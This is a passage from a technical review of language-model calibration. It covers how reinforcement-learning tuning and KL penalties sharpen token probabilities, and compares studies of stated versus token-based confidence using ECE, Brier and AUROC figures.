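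Developers sometimes set β very low, as with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which used 0.001 according to *ARMOR* (2026). In the two-answer example, that value would turn a credence of 0.51 into a token probability of 0.999999998, and undoing the change would take a temperature of about 500. The RLHF policy that Kadavath and colleagues tested needed a temperature of only 2.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3 in the example. The comparison is rough because β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, so halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward.

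With no penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the base model's uncertainty. If several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the same accuracy reward, so the objective permits a collapse onto one wording but doesn't require it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states that any optimum gives probability 1 to a single correct response, but this is true only if there is just one. With a small positive β, the optimum keeps every correct response in the base model's proportions, as Cohen and colleagues note. In either case, an answer with even slightly lower expected reward gets almost no probability.

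Real networks may concentrate probability more than the formula implies, because the formula describes the optimal distribution and a network can represent only some distributions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where a network can't represent the optimal one. With a small β, a slightly higher share of valid responses outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors policies that repeat a few safe responses. *ARMOR* describes such a loss in a 7-billion-parameter math model. Under a standard KL penalty, the model dropped useful reasoning paths that its reference model had followed.

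### Should an accurate answerer be calibrated?

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, defend overconfident token probabilities without relying on the formula. They imagine a coin biased towards heads. If it lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). To be accurate, an answerer should therefore put all the probability on its best guess, however unsure it is.

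The same question can call for different probabilities depending on how it is asked. For example, the question might be which word follows "The keys to the cabinet". A model that simply continues the text should give "are" a probability close to how often writers use it there. A model asked to name the most likely next word should answer "are" almost every time, even if both models have the same information about English.

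Wagner and Abend apply this to factual questions such as a person's date of birth. Suppose one model states a date without qualification and another adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time, even though it is not equally likely to be correct in the two cases. How often a model gives an answer therefore need not show how likely the answer is to be correct. They conclude that a good answerer would have token probabilities above its rate of correct answers, and that calling this a failure of calibration is a "category error".

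The argument doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If ten annotators each have a credence of 0.7 that the answer is Astana and write down their best guess, all ten write "Astana". A model that learns to match those responses under an ordinary log loss will give "Astana" a probability near 1. Wagner and Abend point out that standard training on data made of predictions gives the same concentrated distribution as training for accuracy.

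However, a model can answer accurately without concentrated token probabilities. The coin guesser loses accuracy only because it draws guesses at random. A system can assign heads a probability of 0.6 and still say "heads" every time if its software always picks the most probable option. Wagner and Abend describe this arrangement when they define a predictor as a decision rule applied to a distribution. Their argument applies to sampled answers, which reinforcement learning usually uses during training. It shows why training favors concentration, but not that a calibrated distribution would make the finished system less accurate.

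Base models pose another difficulty for the argument, because they are often well calibrated when a question follows solved examples. Wagner and Abend treat such a prompt as a prediction task, in which probability should concentrate on the best guess. The models are likely calibrated here because written questions and answers mostly come from people who knew the answers, so the best forecast of what such a person wrote gives each answer a probability equal to the model's credence in it. Wagner and Abend also count Kadavath and colleagues among the studies that found language models poorly calibrated, but that study's main result was that large base models are well calibrated on suitably formatted questions.

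Their argument also implies that a tuned model would give every best guess a probability of 1, but measured probabilities vary and usually rise with accuracy. They mention that developers add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution, and this would explain the intermediate values. But then the token probabilities depend on the strength of that penalty as well as on what a good answerer would do.

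Someone who assumes that every model should give an answer with a probability equal to its chance of being right makes a category error. Someone who wants a score for deciding which answers to check does not, because they can measure whether token probabilities match accuracy, whatever the training was for, and must correct the score if they don't match. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead of using token probabilities.

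### Does the formula show that token probabilities measure value?

Rafailov and colleagues point out that every language model is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find that reward. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The reward for a token is its logit minus the soft value of the state it leads to, or just its logit if the token ends the response.

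The recipe works for any model that turns scores into probabilities this way, including a base model or a network with random weights. In related proofs, *LC-ERD* (2026) derives the correspondence for next-token prediction, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives it for SFT. So being able to write a tuned model's logits as Q-values doesn't distinguish that model from one that has never received a reward.

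For a calibrated base model with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the recipe can give rewards of ln 0.7 and ln 0.3 (−0.36 and −1.20), which are the logarithms of the credences. Calling them action values adds nothing unless someone can specify the reward independently, for example from the reward model a developer used. *LC-ERD* also claims that the recovered reward captures the logical consistency of the training text. The algebra doesn't support this, because the recovered reward reproduces whatever probabilities the model has, including those it learned from inconsistent text.

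Even with a known reward, value and belief can coincide. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer's expected reward equals the credence in it. The token probability of 0.945 in the example is high because the credence is 0.7, and a credence of 0.8 would have made it higher. Someone who knows β can recover 0.7 from 0.945, so the token probability still expresses the credence, but on a different scale.

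In tests by Luo and colleagues, a single fitted temperature worked well, which fits the belief reading. This result is also consistent with the value reading, since on questions with agreed answers the true answer is usually also the best one to give. The two readings predict different probabilities in cases like the Almaty example, where people reward a false answer.

The credence can also be lost when β is very small. At a β of 0.001, credences of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to probabilities that a computer may store as exactly 1, and no correction can then recover the difference. GPT-4o Mini often returned raw confidences of exactly 1.0, which may be an example, though rounding in OpenAI's interface could also produce them.

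### Other explanations of the overconfidence

A simpler explanation is that the reward objective is not a proper scoring rule for token probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model has credence p in one of them and gives it with probability q. Its expected accuracy is then pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in q, so unless p is 0.5, the best q is 0 or 1. Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest when q equals p.

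The value reading starts from the same fact but also requires the probabilities to settle at the levels given by the formula. They might instead depend on how long training lasted or which algorithm the developer used. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, as only an approximate way to reach the optimum.

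Xie and colleagues argue that PPO and a newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), keep moving probability towards high-reward actions even though they limit the size of each update. In their view, this makes the model overconfident even when one action is only slightly better than another. If they are right, tuned token probabilities are unreliable measures of both relative value and accuracy.

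Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence through a detail of the algorithm unrelated to the value of an answer. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of outcomes that vary by chance, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while PPO and a third algorithm left them well calibrated. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Removing that division eliminated the overconfidence. However, this task is different from answering factual questions.

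Better accuracy doesn't seem to require worse calibration. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained models, without a reward, to generate text whose features matched those of reference answers. They say that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers hurts calibration. Their method equaled its accuracy and also improved the models' predictions of text. This suggests that the training objective, rather than the gain in accuracy, causes the harm.

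Raters might also prefer certain answer formats, such as a bare letter or a short, direct reply. Training would then raise the probability of those formats, and raw letter probabilities would rise too. But under the formula, if every letter gets the same bonus, the ratios between the letters stay the same. Xiao and colleagues still found large errors after removing the effect of formatting, so a general preference for letters can't explain their results, though a preference for one particular letter could. For free text, a preference for length or detail could shift probability between answers with different content. The overlong summaries from beam search suggest that tuned models do learn something about length.

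Finally, SFT may cause some of the overconfidence. This could happen without any fault in the training, as in the example of the annotators who all write "Astana", and memorizing a small training set could add to it. A model fine-tuned on responses written by an RLHF-trained model, rather than by annotators, would copy that model's sharpened probabilities. These might follow the formula for a reward that the fine-tuned model never received.

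### Experiments that could separate them

Varying β is the most direct test of the value reading. Starting from one calibrated model and using the same accuracy reward, a researcher could train copies with β set to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. On the value reading, a credence of 0.7 should become a token probability of 0.86, 0.945 and 0.992 respectively, with the added log-odds doubling each time β is halved. If confidence keeps rising for as long as training continues, or hardly depends on β, something other than the optimum determines it. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO models at three values of β and compared their win rates and lengths, but did not compare their calibration.

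Doubling all the rewards should have the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale, so the test needs an algorithm without that step.

Changing which answers earn reward would test whether the probabilities express value or belief. If they express value, rewarding the wrong answer "Almaty" should produce log-ratios that recover the assigned rewards rather than the truth. A reward that is the same for every answer should not change the probabilities. If they sharpen anyway, the algorithm is the cause.

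Another useful comparison would keep the reward but change how the objective uses it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which makes the policy's probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two answers with expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 would then have token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model trained this way should stay calibrated if the usual objective causes overconfidence, but not if raters' preferences about format cause it.

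To isolate the effect of SFT, a researcher could train one copy of a base model on verified answers and another on annotators' best guesses, with the same loss and number of passes over the data. If Wagner and Abend are right about training on predictions, only the second copy should become overconfident. If both become overconfident, and increasingly so with each pass, memorization is the more likely cause.

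GX-Chen and colleagues ran an experiment similar to some of these. They raised the rewards of good answers that the starting model seldom gave, by the amount that the formula predicts should make all good answers equally likely. Diversity increased with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Trained models therefore respond to changes in reward in the direction the formula predicts, but the value reading requires exact probabilities, and diversity is a much coarser measure.

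## Did the first comparisons find stated confidence better calibrated?

The first comparisons mostly found stated confidence better calibrated. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked five chatbots how sure they were of their answers. The stated probabilities usually matched accuracy better than agreement among sampled answers did, though the result depended on the prompt and the model. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans had trained a base model to state its confidence, with mixed results.

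### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic questions sorted by operation, number of digits and number format. For each type of question, they measured the share of 100 GPT-3 answers that were right. They then fine-tuned the model to write that share after each answer, as in "Confidence: 59%".

All answers to the same type of question had the same target confidence. The correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore have a low target, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. In an online discussion of the work, Lin, Hilton and Evans explained that scoring the stated confidence against each answer's correctness would have required reinforcement learning.

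The training questions covered addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences. Some test questions instead involved multiplication and division, and others had many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The constant is the single confidence that scored best on the training questions.

| Source of confidence | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
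|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated percentages were clearly better calibrated than token probabilities on the first set but worse on the second, where they did no better than the constant. GPT-3's token probabilities were too low on the first set because they were split among several correct answers. If it gives each of 19 primes a probability of 0.05, for example, it will name a prime 95% of the time, but the token probability of the prime it names is only 0.05. This problem is unrelated to RLHF, which tends to make token probabilities too high.

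The advantage of stated confidence also depended on the training questions. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, its stated percentages scored 0.363 on the questions with many right answers, barely better than the 0.374 for token probabilities.

The experiment gives better evidence about whether a model just copies its token probabilities when it states its confidence. On the prime-number questions, GPT-3's token probabilities were far too low, but its stated confidence was not. On multiplication and division, the types of question where the two measures did badly only partly overlapped. GPT-3 must therefore have used some other information, though it may have used its token probabilities too.

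That information seems to have been in the model before the fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, by putting solved examples with confidence labels in the prompt. It was poorly calibrated with a few examples, but with 50 it did almost as well as the fine-tuned model. Fifty examples cover only a small part of the range of questions, so GPT-3 probably learned from them how to report its uncertainty rather than how to estimate it.

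### Asking chatbots without training them

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat without additional training or examples. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and all 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The models answered in free text, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

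The simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers took the guess with the highest probability as the answer. For comparison, they estimated the token probability of an answer from its share of ten sampled replies. These are the ECE figures for GPT-4:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
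|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sampled replies | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One stated guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four stated guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Ten sampled replies, temperature-scaled | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.334 |
| One stated guess, temperature-scaled | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.156 |
| Four stated guesses, temperature-scaled | 0.039 | 0.059 | 0.144 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence often halves the expected calibration error (ECE). With a single guess, GPT-4's stated confidence did so only on TriviaQA, and it lowered the error by just 8% on SciQ and 21% on TruthfulQA. With four guesses, it lowered the error by 47% on TriviaQA, 74% on SciQ and 56% on TruthfulQA, but the ECE of 0.198 on TruthfulQA is still large.

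The other models followed a similar pattern. Before any scaling, the confidence models stated with a single guess had a lower ECE than the confidence estimated from sampled replies in 12 of 15 comparisons (five models on three tests). When models gave four guesses, their stated confidence had a lower ECE in 14 of the 15.

GPT-3.5's calibration depended heavily on how it was asked. When it gave its answer and probability in the same reply, its ECE on SciQ was 0.234, slightly better than the 0.256 from sampling. When it answered first and gave the probability in a second turn, the ECE rose to 0.340. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the ECE was 0.323. The researchers also asked it whether a proposed answer was true and used samples to estimate P(True), the probability that it would say yes. P(True) had a higher ECE than the sampled answers on all three tests.

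Phrases such as "Almost certain" worked about as well as numbers. When Tian and colleagues used the survey to convert GPT-4's phrases to probabilities, the ECE was 0.148 on SciQ and 0.241 on TruthfulQA, both lower than with a single numerical guess. The ECE fell to 0.028 and 0.082 when they instead set each phrase's probability to the model's measured accuracy when using that phrase. Like temperature scaling, this correction needs questions with known answers.

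Some of the low errors may arise because models tend to state high numbers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. A model that answers this way looks calibrated wherever it gets 80 to 100% of the answers right. In one test, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence for every answer to a set of grade-school math problems. It got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064.

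However, habit can't be the whole explanation, because stated confidence varied with the kind of question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose noticeably less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two tests.

### Why several guesses might help

Tian and colleagues based the idea of asking for several guesses on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider reasons they might be wrong. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a related finding that people are less sure of overly narrow estimates when they have to assign a probability to every interval in the range.

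Another, simpler explanation is that the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about a certain actor. Asked about each year separately, it might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and 60% to 1990. If it has to list both years in one reply, the first number is already in the context when it writes the second, so it could produce lower numbers with a valid total by simple arithmetic, without judging either year any better.

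GPT-4's results after temperature scaling fit this explanation. Before scaling, moving from one guess to four lowered the ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. After scaling, it lowered the ECE only from 0.084 to 0.059 on SciQ and from 0.156 to 0.144 on TruthfulQA. Most of the benefit of four guesses therefore came from lowering confidence overall, which a single fitted temperature can also do. Four guesses are still useful to someone without questions to fit a temperature on.

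The several-guesses prompt has not been reliable in other studies. Xiong and colleagues found it the best of five prompts for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, and no prompt was best on every test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured an ECE of 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with this prompt. Using agreement among sampled answers as the confidence measure gave lower ECEs of 0.220 and 0.170, respectively. Later studies have also disagreed about single guesses.

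### Could the models tell right answers from wrong ones?

ECE doesn't measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so Tian and colleagues also report a measure they call AUC, which is not the AUROC defined earlier. They rank a model's answers by confidence, keep only the most confident, and measure their accuracy. AUC is the average of this accuracy as the share of answers kept goes from none to all.

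AUC depends on how many questions the model gets right as well as on how well its confidence ranks its answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns its confidence at random would have an AUC of about 0.8 but an AUROC of 0.5. The prompts can also change which answers a model gives, so a higher AUC doesn't always mean a better ranking.

GPT-4's AUC barely changed on two of the tests. On TriviaQA it was 0.950 for sampled replies, 0.937 for one stated guess and 0.959 for four. On SciQ the figures were 0.820, 0.843 and 0.815. The AUC rose substantially only on TruthfulQA, from 0.462 to about 0.62 with either prompt.

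Claude 1 was the clearest exception to the general result. When it stated its confidence in a single guess, its ECE was worse than when confidence was estimated from its sampled replies on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216), and slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Its AUC fell on all three tests, most sharply on SciQ, from 0.786 to 0.663. Claude 2 did much better, so not all of Anthropic's models had this weakness.

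For Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence had a lower ECE on every test, but its AUC was also lower on TriviaQA (0.793 versus 0.865) and SciQ (0.648 versus 0.707). Tian and colleagues describe the model's improvement as much less consistent than that of the GPT and Claude models, and they leave open what a model needs in order to learn to state well-calibrated confidence.

Stated confidence had a less consistent advantage on the Brier score than on ECE. After temperature scaling, one guess with a stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled replies in all 15 comparisons, but a lower Brier score in only 10. On TriviaQA, sampled replies had the lower Brier score for four of the five models. Stated confidence had the lower score for four models on SciQ, by at most 0.036, and for all five on TruthfulQA, by up to 0.19.

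Xiong and colleagues also found that token probabilities could be better for ranking answers. In their comparison, methods that used token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.522 for methods that used only the model's text, though both scores are close to chance.

### Were ten samples a fair substitute for token probabilities?

Tian and colleagues relied on sampled replies even for Llama-2-70B-Chat, although anyone can read that model's token probabilities directly.

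Tian and colleagues estimated confidence from ten samples as the share that gave the most common answer, which tends to overstate it. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one makes up 62% of ten replies on average. The effect is smaller when one answer dominates. They also tried 20 samples per question with GPT-3.5, and calibration did not meaningfully improve, so a larger sample would probably not have removed the overconfidence.

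The default settings further distorted the estimates for the Claude models. The software sampled only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least 0.7. If a one-token answer had a probability of 0.72, the software would pick it every time, and the estimate from ten samples would be 1. This put Claude's token probabilities at a greater disadvantage in the comparison than those of the other models, which makes the poor results for Claude 1's stated confidence more striking.

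Estimating confidence from samples also limits what temperature scaling can do. An answer with a token probability of 0.95 has about a 60% chance of appearing in all ten replies. Its estimated confidence is then exactly 1, which temperature scaling cannot lower.

This probably affected the results on TruthfulQA, where the sampled replies' Brier scores after scaling ranged from 0.335 to 0.405 across the five models. Stating 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25, and a high temperature should have brought the scores near that level if it could pull every confidence toward 50%. Temperature scaling narrowed the gap between sampled replies and four stated guesses for GPT-4, but the remaining gap may come partly from the sampling.

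Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, measured all three kinds of confidence for Llama-2-70B-Chat on multiple-choice questions. Their ECE figures show how much the choice of comparison can matter:

| Test | Ten sampled replies | Token probabilities read directly | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.220 | 0.091 | 0.071 |
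| CommonsenseQA | 0.212 | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| MMLU | 0.325 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.351 | 0.173 | 0.311 |

Stated confidence beats the sampled replies on all four tests, but it beats the direct token probabilities on only two, by small margins. Sampling may have created much of the advantage, but the way the error was calculated may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues remark that a low temperature can reduce the ECE of token probabilities by pushing the confidence of many options towards zero, which implies that their figures for token probabilities count every option and not just the chosen one. As with GPT-4's calibration plots, counting every option could roughly halve the error by itself. These figures therefore don't show whether ten samples were a fair substitute for token probabilities.

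Tian and colleagues also never asked a base model to state its confidence. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 only by their token probabilities. Their results show that tuned models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their sampled answers, but not whether tuning had made it worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked base and tuned versions of six newer models to state their confidence. The tuned version's stated percentages were worse calibrated every time.

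## Does the advantage hold in later models and under other measurements?

Later studies have often found that token probabilities match accuracy better than stated confidence does, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues reported. These studies used newer models, but they also used different questions, prompts and ways of reading token probabilities, so the models may not be the cause of the difference. Kim and Kang tested how much the measurement alone can change the result.

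### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang tested five open tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used free-text questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations of model and test. The models wrote an answer and a probability under Tian and colleagues' single-guess prompt. The researchers then kept the same answer, stated probability and correctness verdict, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability, again as a geometric mean.

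| Source of confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in every context. The ECEs for token probability were nearly equal, but the errors were in opposite directions. After a bare question, token probability averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. In the prompt that produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Token probabilities were usually better calibrated in that prompt when the model got more than half of its answers right, but never when it got fewer than half right.

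Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed whether stated confidence was the better-calibrated measure in 8 of the 20 settings. The switch changed the difference between the two ECEs by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average difference of 0.304 after the bare question.

The ranking of answers changed too. Token AUROC was higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 settings, a difference that no change of temperature could produce. For the same answers, a researcher who read token probabilities after a bare question would conclude that stated confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but would usually conclude the reverse with the original prompt.

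Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one piece at a time. Replacing the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well had little further effect on the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably helped because a tuned model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so the probability of starting with "Astana" partly measures how likely the model is to skip the words "The capital of Kazakhstan is". He et al. found a similar problem in base models that seldom replied with just a letter.

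There is also a selection effect because the software picked the most probable token at each step, which tends to give an answer a high token probability in the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang compared these answers with those the same models gave under the short-guess instruction. The original answers scored 0.187 higher on average in the original prompt, but the two sets scored almost the same after a bare question.

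A correction fitted in one context doesn't carry over to another. Kim and Kang fitted a flexible correction to token scores. When they applied it in the same context, the Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the original prompt. Using the correction fitted in the other context worsened these scores by 0.124 and 0.149. This matters in practice for temperature scaling because a developer may fit the temperature under one prompt and use the model under another.

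The rule for marking answers can also affect the comparison. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer that contained a reference answer or was contained in one. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy from 49% to 39% on the three tests other than TruthfulQA. With a bare question as the prompt, this brought accuracy closer to the low token scores and further from the stated probabilities, so the comparison moved by 0.181 in favor of token probability. With the original prompt, where both measures were too high, it moved by only 0.005.

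The change of context mattered at least as much in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as it did in the small ones. It mattered less on multiple-choice questions, probably because even the plainer prompt asks for a single letter. On these questions, the context changed the difference between the ECEs by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed the difference by 0.343 on SciQ.

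Base models showed a weaker effect. The context changed the comparison by 0.140 for ECE and 0.137 for AUROC, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of the 20 settings. The weaker effect could mean that tuning makes token probabilities more dependent on the instruction. But base models often ignored the requested format, so the researchers could use only 12% of the questions for Ministral and 16% for Llama, compared with over 90% for the two Qwen models. The remaining questions may not be typical.

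### Rating answers that the researchers supplied

Stated confidence also depends on details that should not matter. In a separate test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into each model's reply and let the model add only the probability. The models did react to the answer, giving an average probability of 0.183 when it belonged to a different question.

They were much worse at telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. The right answer received only 0.056 more confidence. In 46% of the pairs both answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more.

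The wording of an answer had a larger effect than this. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models' confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative. When the researchers used that alternative as the right answer, confidence was slightly higher for the plausible wrong answer.

On questions they had answered wrongly, the models also scored their own answer 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer and about the same as the correct answer.

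These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.702 in the main comparison. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can do fairly well by stating lower confidence on hard questions, whatever answer it gives. The supplied answers test whether it can distinguish between answers to the same question. This is difficult because the models had answered only 24% of these questions correctly themselves, and a model that doesn't know the answer should rate the candidates about equally, but it should also rate both low. The models gave the plausible wrong answers an average confidence of 0.761, and the right answers slightly more, although the two can't both be correct.

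### Why other comparisons disagree

Xiong and colleagues found that token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did, but they made this comparison on GPT-3, whose stated confidence was the worst of the five models they tested. Averaged over eight tests, GPT-3's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.520 and an AUROC of 0.513, compared with 0.180 and 0.627 for GPT-4. Because GPT-3's stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, it was easy for token probability to do better. The probability of GPT-3's final-answer tokens had a higher AUROC than its stated confidence in nine of ten comparisons (five tests with two prompts each) and a lower ECE in seven.

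In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on how researchers combined token probabilities. One score multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which gives a number close to zero for long replies. On grade-school math problems with the several-guesses prompt, GPT-3 got only 11.5% right, and this score had the lowest ECE of all, 0.077. When GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning, it got 52.3% right, and the score had the highest ECE, 0.523. When confidence is always near zero, ECE is close to the model's accuracy, so the low ECE came from GPT-3's low accuracy.

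Steyvers and Peters (2025) write in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that studies consistently find that token likelihoods separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. They cite only one study for this, by Xiong and colleagues.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which researchers sometimes also cite, measured the confidence people infer from a model's explanation of its answer, not the number the model gives when asked. It compared token-based confidence with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The readers overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Explanations that expressed doubt when the token-based confidence was low brought the readers'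 estimates closer to the truth.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four tuned models to write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer to questions that people had typed into Google. They also turned token probability into a similar label, using a cutoff chosen from a fifth of the questions and their correct answers. The table gives the share of answers for which each label matched whether the answer was correct. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracy, gives the share for a rule that labels every answer uncertain.

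| Model | Accuracy | Stated label | Token probability with fitted cutoff | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 40% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 53% | 67% | 58% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are a more accurate guide than stated labels to whether a model knows an answer. For the two open models, though, most of the advantage comes from the cutoff, which reflects how often the model is wrong on this kind of question, while stated labels have no such adjustment. The results for the two GPT-3.5 models support the conclusion better, since their token probabilities beat the constant rule by 6 and 10 percentage points.

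The difference was clearest when Ni and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to name the parents of celebrities. It answered 58% correctly, so giving every answer the same label could match correctness at most 58% of the time. Its token probabilities matched correctness 77% of the time, and its stated labels 62%. Even without a cutoff, token probability generally had the stronger correlation with correctness. However, the stated labels had only two values, which limited their correlation, and a stated percentage might have done better.

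### A comparison of 80 models

The largest comparison points the other way on ranking. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt told it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read the reply without the number and scored how confident it sounded. These are the results for seven of the models:

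| Model | Accuracy | Stated: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Token: ECE | Token: AUROC | Hedging: ECE | Hedging: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.684 | 0.166 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.208 | 0.706 | 0.125 | 0.646 | 0.194 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 0.286 | 0.740 | 0.240 | 0.676 | 0.274 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.721 | 0.091 | 0.707 | 0.162 | 0.744 |
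| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.790 | 0.164 | 0.703 | 0.097 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.165 | 0.712 | 0.153 | 0.615 | 0.183 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.688 | 0.218 | 0.705 |

Token probability has the lower ECE for six of the seven, but stated confidence ranks answers at least as well for all seven. This is the opposite of the usual claim that a tuned model's token probabilities are on the wrong scale but rank answers well.

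The likely reason is that Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, instead of using the probability of the answer letter. That average mostly reflects how predictable the prose is. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For every model in the table except Grok 3, that sum is between 0.84 and 0.88, although accuracy ranges from 60% to 79%. GPT-4.1's token score therefore looks well calibrated mainly because the model gets about 80% of the questions right.

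Hedging gave the best average results across all 80 models, partly because the judge gave low confidence to replies that broke the format. Small models often produced such replies, many of which were wrong. Tao and colleagues give this as the reason hedging ranked answers better for some small models than for large ones.

Their results also include base and tuned versions of Qwen3 at six sizes. They write that post-training improved all three measures, but in their own figures the ECE of token probability rose at every size, for example from 0.310 to 0.363 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The ECE of stated confidence fell at every size, from 0.359 to 0.320 for the same model, partly because accuracy rose. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found the opposite for stated percentages in their six models.

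### Stated numbers cluster near the top of the scale

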